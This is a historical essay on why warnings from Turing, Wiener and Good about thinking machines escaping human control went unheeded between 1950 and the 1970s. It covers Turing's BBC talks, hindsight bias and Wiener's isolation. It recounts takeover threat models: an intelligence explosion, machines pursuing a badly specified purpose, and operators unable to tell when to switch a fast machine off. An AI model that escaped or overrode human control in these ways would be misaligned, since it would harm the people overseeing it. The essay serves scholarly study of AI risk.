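# Why early warnings about thinking machines went largely unheeded for decades

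## The warnings, and what it means for a warning to be unheeded

Between about 1950 and 1976, several founders of computing warned publicly that thinking machines might one day escape human control or put large numbers of people out of work. They included Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer; Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics; and I. J. Good, a statistician who had helped build and run code-breaking machines at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. They had access to the BBC, the journal *Science* and popular publishers. Yet the control of intelligent machines did not become a lasting research field or a subject of government policy until the 2000s and 2010s.

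A control warning is a public or professional statement that intelligent machines might act against human interests or take decisions away from people. The term separates these warnings from those about jobs, which had a different history.

### Three warnings

On 15 May 1951, Turing gave a radio talk on the BBC's Third Programme, which Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, calls the densest in a series of five. Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the species would feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, where he said that thinking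 machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control". Whether he meant this as a warning is open to dispute.

Wiener's warning changed over ten years. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, sorted decision-making machines by whether they could learn. A machine that cannot learn follows its rules to the letter, which is dangerous if nobody has examined them, while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would. He thought the machines were still too crude to take over, and was more afraid that some people would use them to control the rest. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attributed more of the danger to how the machine itself operates. A learning machine may work so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after the damage, so they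 had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and he called this process an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers usually drop this condition. They also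 tend to drop Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Turing, Wiener and Good described different dangers. In Turing's account, machines take control because they are cleverer than people. Wiener wrote that machines can outdo people at a task without surpassing human intelligence, and the disaster he described requires only a fast machine with a badly stated purpose. Good worried about runaway self-improvement. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, makes much the same distinction between Wiener's problem of purpose and the additional threat that Good saw in rapid self-improvement.

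The three men also asked for different things. Turing made no request in his talks that anyone could have granted. Wiener wanted people to settle what they really wanted before they switched the machine on. Good wanted the machine built, and five years later he asked for an association to consider its implications and for the safeguards to be thoroughly discussed by 1980. His proposal appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas posted on the internet forum LessWrong.

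### Cybernetics, symbolic AI and the AI winters

Wiener named cybernetics in 1948, and used the word for the study of how animals and machines alike regulate themselves and exchange information. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. A nervous system steadies a moving arm in a similar way. *Cybernetics*, an introduction from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes the field as ranging from such devices to whole social organisations.

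In symbolic AI, programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols and had the machine derive conclusions from them step by step. This approach dominated AI from the late 1950s to the 1980s. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fall sharply. Historians usually count two, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
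| 1950 | Wiener restates his argument for the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1951 | Turing gives his two BBC talks |
| 1956 | A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launches artificial intelligence as a field under that name |
| 1960 | *Science* prints Wiener's article on machines and their purposes |
| 1965 | Good publishes his paper on the ultraintelligent machine |
| 1968 | Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* opens |
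| 1970 | Good proposes an association to consider such machines |
| 1973 | The mathematician James Lighthill criticises AI research in a report for Britain's Science Research Council; the first AI winter sets in around this time |
| 1976 | Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in a book that people should not hand certain decisions to computers |
| Late 1980s | Second AI winter |
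| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Elon Musk gives $10 million for research on keeping AI safe |

People kept raising the idea in the middle of this period. Lukeprog's list has six entries from 1970 through 1993, including two by Good himself and one novel. The list is incomplete and covers only new arguments, so it is a poor guide to how much people discussed old ones. Still, the authors come from several disciplines, and there is little sign of a group working together. Critch and Russell's much shorter history skips from Good to 2001, and the earliest technical proposals it cites for dealing with the problem date from 2014.

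### Four degrees of heeding

"Unheeded" could mean that nobody listened, or that everybody listened and did nothing. It helps to split heeding into four degrees:

- A warning is *heard* if it reaches its audience. Sales, audience estimates and press coverage are evidence of this.
- It is *answered* if experts argue with it, for or against. A reply counts even when it is hostile, as long as it deals with the claim.
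- It is *worked on* if it produces research: papers that build on one another, or grants and posts.
- It is *acted on* if it changes rules, money or practice.

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case against rushing to the hydrogen bomb shows that a warning can be heard, answered and studied and still fail. Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bombs, urged the American government to delay the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and first try again to negotiate with the Soviet Union, according to the historian Steve Heims's introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book. Officials heard him, and those who wanted the bomb quickly argued back. His warning reached the third degree when a State Department panel that he chaired in 1952 studied whether to postpone the first test. It never reached the fourth, because the United States held the test that November. In 1954 a security hearing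 judged him a security risk.

Two cautions apply to the scale. First, people can read a book without taking in its warning. American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* describes American intellectuals avidly discussing *Cybernetics* at the end of 1948 while they struggled with its mathematics, logic and neurophysiology. The book included Wiener's warning about the concentration of power, but we can't tell from its fame alone how many readers took that warning in. Second, the response has to match the claim. A government commission on unemployment does not address a warning about control, however many experts sit on it.

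### Seven explanations and how to test them

Several of the proposed explanations could be true at once, and silence would fit any of them. Telling them apart requires knowing who spoke, when, and above all what reasons people gave for not pursuing the matter.

Wiener's warnings may have gone unheeded because he was isolated from his colleagues. Heims wrote that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric outside mathematics, and that his open refusal to do military work offended or embarrassed them. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* reports that Heims typically heard such answers when he asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns over several years. If isolation explains the neglect, colleagues should have dismissed Wiener without addressing his argument, and a better-connected scientist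 should have got further with the same argument. The explanation is doubtful if well-regarded insiders also warned about controlling machines and achieved no more than he did.

A second possibility is that Wiener's field declined and interest in the question of control declined with it. The encyclopedia entry *Cybernetics* describes a decline of the classical form of the subject before a revival in the early 1970s. If this explanation is right, discussion of control should have thinned out as cyberneticians lost posts and money, and lasted longest where they kept them. The researchers who built symbolic AI should also have dropped the question along with the older field's methods. But if hardly anyone worked on control even when cybernetics was in fashion, the field's decline cannot explain the neglect.

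Wiener also warned about jobs, and that worry may have crowded out his warning about control. In his 1950 book he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and in *God and Golem* (1964) he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". If the debate over jobs and cybernation, the 1960s word for automation directed by computers, displaced the question of control, then official bodies that took up Wiener's warnings should have kept the part about employment and left out the rest, and interest in both should have faded once the fear of mass unemployment passed. Evidence that the two worries always had separate audiences, or that the jobs debate brought new people to the question of control, would count against this explanation.

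The warnings may have gone unheeded because researchers had nothing they could do about them. Sociologists of science call a problem doable if people can work on it and show progress with existing methods, funding and careers. Without a doable problem, even experts who agreed with Good would have had no next step. If this explanation is right, the record should contain sympathetic readers who started no projects, and research should have begun soon after somebody stated the problem in a form others could use. A workable proposal that nobody took up would be strong evidence against it. At least some material for such a proposal existed by 1960, when Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

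The warnings may also have gone unheeded because people associated them with science fiction. Critch and Russell trace the first recognition of the danger to fiction, citing Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek's robots in 1920, and Wilks calls artificial superintelligence a staple of the genre. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good anticipated this difficulty, granting that his remarks "might appear fanciful to some readers" and saying that they deserved emphasis outside science fiction. If the association led people to ignore the warnings, we would expect critics to have dismissed them by mentioning a film or a novel, and scientists who shared the concern to have worried about looking foolish. The explanation would be weaker if critics gave technical reasons and never mentioned fiction, or if there were signs that stories brought the warnings a larger and more serious audience than they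 would otherwise have had.

The sixth explanation combines two that predict different things. The first is that the machines were weak. Wiener wrote in the 1950s that they did not have a thousandth part of a human being's purposive independence, and a reasonable person could have concluded that the problem could wait. If this explains the neglect, it should have begun at once and eased as machines improved. The second is that confident forecasts about AI failed, which lowered trust in any talk of superhuman machines. In that case, neglect should have deepened after the missed forecasts, and critics should have cited them. If the control question got no more attention in AI's confident years than in its winters, failed forecasts can hardly have caused the neglect. In 1960 Wiener offered another explanation, blaming a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into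 it, so that people can always step in. Somebody who holds that belief might stay calm however good the machines become.

Last, researchers may have had reasons to keep quiet. Heims describes a postwar partnership in which the American government supplied the money and scientists did the research, and he says that Wiener avoided government and corporate funds that might compromise his independence. A scientist whose laboratory depended on such money, and on the promise of intelligent machines, had less freedom to dwell on their dangers. A gap between what researchers said in private and in public would be good evidence for this explanation, as would a pattern of people speaking up only once they had tenure, a pension or some other source of income. Examples of researchers who talked openly about machines taking over and kept their grants would be evidence against it.

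## Turing's 1951 remarks and the danger of hindsight

It is hard to show that anyone in 1951 took Turing's sentence about machines taking control for a warning, and some of the scholars who know his work best think he was joking. So although the sentence looks like a plain warning from the most famous name in computing, and no research or policy followed from it, people may not have had a warning to ignore.

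### Who heard the talks

Turing's remark about turning off the power comes from his May 1951 BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the Third Programme repeated on 3 July. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, gives a 1949 estimate of around 90,000 listeners for a Third Programme broadcast, and the audience seems not to have grown in the next few years. The Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual network, had about 1 per cent of the radio audience, against 60 per cent for the Light Programme and 39 per cent for the Home Service, according to Jones's figures. Academics and artists made up an unusually large part of its audience, so it might have been a good place for a warning meant for scientists.

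People heard Turing's talk and a few answered it, but the surviving responses address his claim that machines could think rather than any danger. Jones found one review, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not "because it frightens me". Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow, wrote Turing a four-page letter, mostly about the suggestion that programming a machine to think would be like teaching it. Strachey later founded a programming research group at Oxford, so the talk's best-documented effect was to encourage a man who would build up the subject. In *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), a chapter from the centenary edition of her memoir, Turing's mother Sara recalled general agreement that he had put his case very clearly.

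The sentence about machines taking control comes from the other talk, about which much less is known. The introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)* in Jack Copeland's collection *The Essential Turing* (2004) places the talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester. A panel discussed each guest's talk, and its regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing Archive's *AMT/B/4*, the catalogue entry for the typescripts at King's College, Cambridge, dates the talk only to about 1951. It is missing from Jones's list of BBC broadcasts on such machines for which texts survive. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* also omits it, counting two recorded talks, both on the Third Programme, in May 1951 and January 1952. There is no audience figure for the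 talk and no record of the panel's reply to the sentence.

Publication did little to draw attention to the remarks. The 1992 volume of Turing's collected works on machine intelligence omitted the May script, although a reader would expect to find it there, and the script came out in 1999 in a volume of the series *Machine Intelligence*. The "Heretical Theory" talk was in print by 2004 at the latest, when Copeland included it in his collection. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes Copeland calling the vision of the future at the end of the talk "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". Clear examples of people quoting the sentence as a warning seem to come later. In 2012 lukeprog listed it as an early argument that thinking machines could lead quickly to a machine takeover, and by then AI risk already had a literature.

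The fear was already public. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 Oxford University Press blog post, recounts that newspapers in the late 1940s told readers "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control". Other speakers in the May series tried to calm such talk. The mathematician Douglas Hartree told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", though Newman, who spoke next, was less sure. Turing disagreed outright. He accepted that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but said we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be. He was discussing whether a machine could be original and drew no lesson about safety, but this point is much closer to Wiener's 1960 warning than the sentence about taking control is.

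### A forecast or a joke

The strongest evidence that Turing was mocking fears of thinking machines comes from his related remarks. He told *The Times* in June 1949 that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. In the May 1951 talk he compared the danger from machines with the danger that the pig or the rat might supersede us. In the other talk he cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a satire. The Oxford University Press post concludes from these remarks that Turing "satirized both dystopian and utopian views", and notes that he called the prospect "remote". Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, also finds "gentle mockery", but acknowledges that his humour had "a serious edge".

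Some of this evidence looks weaker in context. Turing called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and added that it "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". Proudfoot quotes the first of these phrases in full, but the blog post quotes only the word "remote". Turing's joke about the pig and the rat also sets up a serious contrast. He says that we have lived beside them for so long that we expect no trouble from them for several million years, but that "this new danger is much closer" and, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

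Turing's reference to *Erewhon* gives more support to the view that he was joking. The Creativity Post's *Intelligent Machinery Revisited* points out that Butler's machines never take control, because the Erewhonians destroy them first. A listener who knew the novel could well have thought Turing was teasing people who feared machines.

Gonçalves takes a position between the two readings. He finds the same argument in what Turing wrote and said every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that it was more than a joke. On his account, Turing believed the forecast and aimed the irony at intellectuals, who had the most to lose from a rival in thinking. The first objection to intelligent machines that Turing listed in a 1948 report was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have such a rival. Gonçalves thinks Turing even hoped that the machines would spread power more widely by taking it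 from people who exploited their cleverness. The mathematician Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, wrote that in him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

This seems the best of the three readings. Turing meant the forecast seriously but did not much mind if it came true. It still counts as a warning about machines taking control, but it gave people very little to act on.

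People at the time had the same trouble with his tone. A 1949 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* said of the sonnet remark, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm things down with a note in the same issue and suggested that the most promising work lay within mathematics.

Later judgements of these warnings have tended to depend on how capable machines were at the time. In 1981 Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, judged that Wiener's fears had been unjustified. The Oxford University Press post argued from AI's progress up to that point that the time to plan for dystopia or utopia was far off. Advances since then have made that judgement outdated, and a reader today is likely to make the opposite mistake of giving the early warnings too much credit.

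### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account and four possible endings. Four other groups were also told that one of the endings had really happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four were told something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending based on the account.

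Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who had read that the British won. False endings had a similar effect, raising the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent among students who believed it had happened. In all 24 comparisons across the events and groups, students who had read an ending rated it more likely than those who had read none, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

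Fischhoff also asked how much each fact in the account mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class that rated the account, students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.78, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11.

The other two experiments tested whether people can set the knowledge aside. Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have done without it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points too high. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Among the 94, those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

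Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by psychologists' standards. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 looked for the effect and for a possible link to depressive symptoms, and FORRT records both as failed replications. The bias is a good reason for care, but we can't assume that it distorts every reading of the past by ten points.

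For Turing's talks, the finding about relevance probably matters more than the one about probability. People who know what computers became will naturally think that machines taking control was the point of the "Heretical Theory" talk, but listeners in 1951 had less reason to. Maurice Wilkes, who had built Cambridge University's computer, closed the May series by saying that only a handful of electronic digital computers were in operation and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge.

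The students in Fischhoff's experiments knew, or thought they knew, how the war had ended, but nobody knows how the development of thinking machines will end. Turing's sentence stands out now because machines have become very capable and AI risk has become a recognised subject, but neither of these shows that he was right about who would end up in control.

### People read as precursors

In a 2016 article, Jones warns against reading present attitudes back into the early years of a technology. Historians call the result Whig history, a story in which the past leads step by step to the present. Such stories depend on precursors, people whom later writers treat as early members of a field that did not exist in their lifetimes.

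The main problem with hindsight is that it hides the question a precursor was asking. On the BBC in those years, the question was what thinking is. Jones finds that most of the mathematicians and physicists treated computers as calculating machines and explained their simple operations to show that the machines did not think. Speakers with a background in biology were more willing to use machines as models of the brain, and Turing was closer to them than to his fellow mathematicians. The speakers hardly discussed danger. Wiener, who spoke about factories and lost jobs two weeks before Turing's May talk, is the only broadcaster Jones knows of who saw that computers might raise social issues. It makes little sense to blame these people for neglecting a field that would not exist for another fifty years.

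Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, posted under the name Lukeprog, shows how later writers assemble a line of forerunners. He included ideas that bore on AI as a possible catastrophe and left out those that concerned only whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. This rule is reasonable, but only someone who already has the modern subject in mind could apply it. Under the heading "Precursor idea to intelligence explosion", he lists the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1948 and 1949 was discussing how automata might build other automata more complex than themselves. Muehlhauser uses Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* to illustrate "perverse instantiation", a term he took from a book Bostrom had not yet published.

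In the timeline's entry on Turing, Muehlhauser cuts the remark about machines talking to one another to sharpen their wits, and ends the last sentence just before it mentions Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler has the first entry in the timeline, so Muehlhauser wasn't hiding him. But the cuts remove the words that make people wonder about Turing's tone, so the quotation reads as a flat prediction.

Muehlhauser also wrote that the ideas developed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind". That may be true, but a series of quotations can't establish it without letters, citations or meetings to show that one author had read another. Muehlhauser gave a better reason for the work when a commenter doubted that it was worth his time. He said a history like this can help people estimate how often others reach such conclusions independently. It does this quite well if its examples are treated as a minimum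 count.

### A hundred imaginary alarms

Lists of forerunners cause a further problem for anyone who wants to know why warnings fail. Suppose people raised 100 alarms about new technologies in the mid-twentieth century.

| | Proved right | Proved wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Heeded | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A historian of unheeded warnings will usually collect only those that were both right and ignored. If 9 of 12 such warnings came from outsiders, meaning people with no standing in the field they were worried about, that would not by itself show that they were ignored because they were outsiders.

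Whether this is true depends on the other cells. Suppose outsiders raised the same share of all the ignored alarms, 45 out of 60. If they also raised 30 of the 40 heeded ones, their share is 75 per cent in both groups, and being an outsider made no difference. If they raised only 10 of the 40, people ignored 82 per cent of the outsiders' alarms and only 33 per cent of everyone else's, and being an outsider looks like a serious handicap. The 12 cases would look the same either way, so studying them more closely would not show which is true.

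Explaining why warnings fail requires comparing ignored warnings with heeded ones that looked similar at the time. Which of them later proved right matters little for this comparison, since the people who had to respond could not know that.

Whether a warning was right matters for a separate question, whether the people who ignored it should have known better. In the table, people ignored 60 per cent of the right alarms and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so they evidently could not tell them apart. Someone who dismissed all 100 would have been correct 80 times. To blame that person for the other 20, a critic would have to identify something visible at the time that distinguished them from the 80 false alarms.

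Warnings about control are hard to classify even under this scheme, because nobody can yet say which column they belong in. The newspapers that predicted "the monster in control" should be in the table as much as Turing should, although Muehlhauser's timeline doesn't include them.

Selecting warnings in hindsight distorts our idea of how common they were and how unusual it was to ignore them, but it doesn't weaken what Turing said. Whether machines can outstrip human powers and take control depends on the machines, not on why somebody picked out his sentence in 2012.

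The objection to precursors can also go too far, because at least one person at the time did connect Turing's machines with a loss of control. Gonçalves quotes a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, which *The Times* printed three days after it published Turing's remarks in June 1949. Trethowan brought up the Erewhonians and warned of the "possible hostility of the machines". He wondered how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions, and urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.

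## Wiener's isolation after 1950 and how his warnings were received

Wiener became something of an outsider among American scientists after the Second World War, and many of them stopped taking him seriously on anything except mathematics. But his isolation explains less than it seems to about why his warnings went unheeded. A large public read them, and the man who had written the program Wiener used as an example argued with him in print. No research followed, but a better-liked scientist making the same argument probably wouldn't have inspired any either.

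### An outsider by choice

Much of Wiener's isolation was his own doing, and it began before he had published any warning about machines. He resigned from the National Academy of Sciences in a letter dated 22 September 1941, before the United States entered the war. In the letter, which the mathematician Irving Segal quotes in the Academy's memoir of Wiener, his objection was to honours and had nothing to do with weapons or automation. He called medals and prizes "an abomination" and did not want to belong to any scientific body with more than one grade of member. The Academy's president, Frank Jewett, tried to talk him out of resigning, and its council accepted the resignation "with regret".

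Wiener refused military work after the war. He had spent part of the war on the mathematics of predicting an aircraft's path so that guns could hit it. Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*, by his biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, recounts that his classified report became known as the "Yellow Peril" because of its bright yellow covers. In late 1946 a researcher at the aircraft company Boeing asked him for a copy for a guided missile project. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed Wiener's refusal in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that Boeing could get the report from the government anyway, so his refusal could only be a protest.

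The refusal was awkward for cybernetics, his own field. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, describes the field as a by-product of the war, and Wiener was now rejecting the people who had funded it.

Accounts of how his colleagues reacted differ. Heims wrote that the refusal offended or embarrassed most of them. Davis (2005), who was a student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the time, recalls in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius* that most mathematicians respected the decision but carried on with whatever work they liked. The *Atlantic*'s editor even called Wiener's indignation typical of many American scientists. Neither Heims nor Davis suggests that the refusal led to his losing his job. He stayed at MIT until his death in 1964, although the institute was deeply involved in government-funded research.

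### The break with McCulloch's group

In 1951 Wiener cut himself off from his closest scientific allies. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, had moved from Illinois to MIT to work with him, bringing a group of younger men Wiener called "the boys". They included Jerome Lettvin, later a leading experimental biologist, and the mathematician Walter Pitts. Wiener wrote an angry letter to the president of MIT ending all connection with the group, and never resumed contact. McCulloch never found out why, according to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who reviewed Conway and Siegelman's biography of Wiener for The New York Review of Books in 2005.

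The biographers, Conway and Siegelman, blame Wiener's wife, Margaret. Brown (2006) summarises their case in a review that shares the biography's title, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*. Margaret hated McCulloch for his drinking, his politics and his freewheeling life, and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depressions, so she told Wiener that several of McCulloch's young men had taken advantage of their daughter Barbara years earlier. The biographers say that the story was false and that Wiener believed it without checking.

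Brown finds this argument compelling. Dyson also thought the evidence seemed convincing, but he pointed out how narrow it was. The claim that Margaret made the accusation comes from a single informant, Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who was Wiener's friend and collaborator. Rosenblueth told the story ten years later to Lettvin, whom the biographers interviewed, and to others. Rosenblueth died in 1970 and Margaret in 1989, so neither could answer questions. The daughters who opened the family papers to the biographers had not been on speaking terms with their mother. Dyson remarked that such evidence would not convict a murderer. The cause of the break is much less certain than the break itself.

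Wiener's break with McCulloch and Pitts did great harm to the people involved. Davis writes that McCulloch fell into a long depression and that Pitts collapsed completely, while Brown reports the biographers' view that the break ended cybernetics as a unified field. Its effect on Wiener's warning about control is less clear. By Dyson's account, the group had planned to connect Wiener's theory of feedback with living nerve cells and brains. If they had stayed together, they would probably have gone on studying brains.

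### The FBI

The FBI also suspected Wiener, because he wrote to and met scientists all over the world whatever their politics. Conway and Siegelman give two chapters of their biography to the years from 1947 to 1954, when, in Davis's summary, the bureau treated him with hostility. The trouble eased by the end of 1954, when the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy, the leader of the hunt for communists. Davis had sat in on one of Wiener's courses and knew several scientists who had suffered severe harassment, but he didn't know Wiener was among them until he read the biography. If that was typical, the FBI's suspicion can't have done much to lower Wiener's standing with his colleagues.

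Little of the official record is easy to check. In *Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)*, the journalist JPat Brown (2018) asked the FBI for any files on Wiener that it had already processed for release, and the result was "No Responsive Documents". The request covered only processed files, so the bureau may still have had one on him. Having a file would not show that Wiener was marginal. LSE's *Book Review* (2019), on a collection of FBI files about sixteen scientists, mentions a hefty file on the physicist Richard Feynman and a background check on Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

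### A reputation for eccentricity

The best evidence for the isolation explanation is Heims's judgement that most of Wiener's colleagues thought him "an eccentric at best" outside mathematics. Although Heims admired Wiener's politics, and Dyson complained that Heims had stood between his characters and the audience in an earlier book, others remembered Wiener in much the same way. Davis admits that he and his fellow students found Wiener laughable. EBSCO's biographical entry quotes Stephen Toulmin, a historian of ideas, who in 1964 called Wiener "the most peculiar American" of his experience.

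Davis also saw how colleagues reacted when Wiener turned away from mathematics. In November 1949 Wiener gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture and talked about feedback in artificial limbs. Davis, who sat in the front row, does not recall him writing any equations. Midway through, a heckler in the gallery shouted, "Wiener, where's the mathematics?"

Wiener's oddness was not new, however. By Dyson's account, in the decades before 1945 people at MIT were already learning to hide when they saw him coming, because he would talk at great length to anyone he met. They still respected him, and in those years he made his name in pure mathematics, joined the Academy and did war work. His eccentricity alone did not stop scientists from using his ideas. If it mattered more after the war, this was probably because he had begun telling them how to behave.

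The 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* is milder than the first, published in 1950. Heims compared the two in his introduction to the reprint. In the 1950 edition, Wiener said that he was devoting the book to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings". He denounced loyalty oaths for teachers as a new inquisition, and he closed the book by calling the FBI a political censor and comparing it to the Soviet secret police. Most of this criticism of America is gone from the 1954 edition, which Wiener organised around the influence on modern life of the physicist Willard Gibbs, who had brought statistics into physics.

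Heims missed the bluntness of the first edition and thought somebody had apparently "cleaned up" the text. He was not surprised that a publisher would want a different focus in 1954, the year of the Oppenheimer hearing. He had no document showing that the publisher asked for the changes, and he noted that Wiener, busy with other projects, must have agreed to them. The changes he lists concern politics and business more than machines. The 1954 edition lost much of Wiener's attack on American power but kept his warning that a learning machine need not decide as its owners would.

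### The essay that *The New York Times* never printed

In 1949 *The New York Times* asked Wiener to write about "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be", but the essay never appeared. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), which draws on Wiener's papers, describes a mix-up over drafts rather than an attempt to silence him. The Sunday editor, Lester Markel, was dissatisfied with the first draft and asked for a rewrite, which Wiener sent. In August another editor wrote that he thought Wiener had lost "some of your best material" and asked him to resend the first draft so that the paper could combine the two. The *Times* had not kept a copy, and Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, had left his in his office at MIT. He replied that fetching it would annoy several people and that it was best to abandon the project. A week later the editor sent back the second draft.

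Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* says that the *Times* rejected both drafts, and Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* says it kept asking for rewrites. According to the letters Markoff quotes, the *Times* still wanted the essay when Wiener gave up on it. The MIT archive labels its eight-page typescript "version 3", so there may have been more drafts than Markoff mentions. The typescript went unnoticed until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, came across it in the archive.

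The essay would have plainly warned the paper's Sunday readers about the difficulty of controlling machines. In *The Machine Age*, Wiener (1949) wrote that machines will do what people tell them to do, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener also warned that if people build machines that learn from experience, any independence they grant them is also "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He added that the genie will not willingly go back into the bottle.

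Printing it probably would not have changed much. Wiener published a similar argument in his book the following year, and he had no trouble getting into newspapers. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported his view on 18 August 1950, in a story that opened with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will" and that the website Afflictor has reprinted.

### A large audience

Both *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings* became best sellers, according to Dyson. Hong (2004) adds in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that *God and Golem*, Wiener's last book on the subject, was also widely read and reviewed. By 1961 Wiener was famous enough, and associated closely enough with the danger of thinking machines, to be the punchline of a comic poem. Felicia Lamport's "A Sigh for Cybernetics", which Hong quotes, describes machines that outwit their masters until scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat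 of Wieners".

Scientific institutions also gave Wiener a platform. He spoke in Chicago on 27 December 1959 at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In May 1960 the association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version of the lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He received the National Medal of Science in 1964, two months before his death. Segal says that Wiener hesitated to accept it because he worried about his independence.

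The medal is weaker evidence than the article, because colleagues who admired Wiener's mathematics and ignored everything else could have supported the award without changing their minds. The article was a warning about machines, addressed to scientists, and *Science* printed it even though Wiener was supposedly an embarrassment to them.

The article also contained an argument that scientists could have examined. One of Wiener's examples was a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

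He also explained why an off switch might not help. Patients with locomotor ataxia can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the operators of a very fast machine may have the power to stop it but lack the information, and "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at "strategic moments" would be little use to operators who could not recognise those moments.

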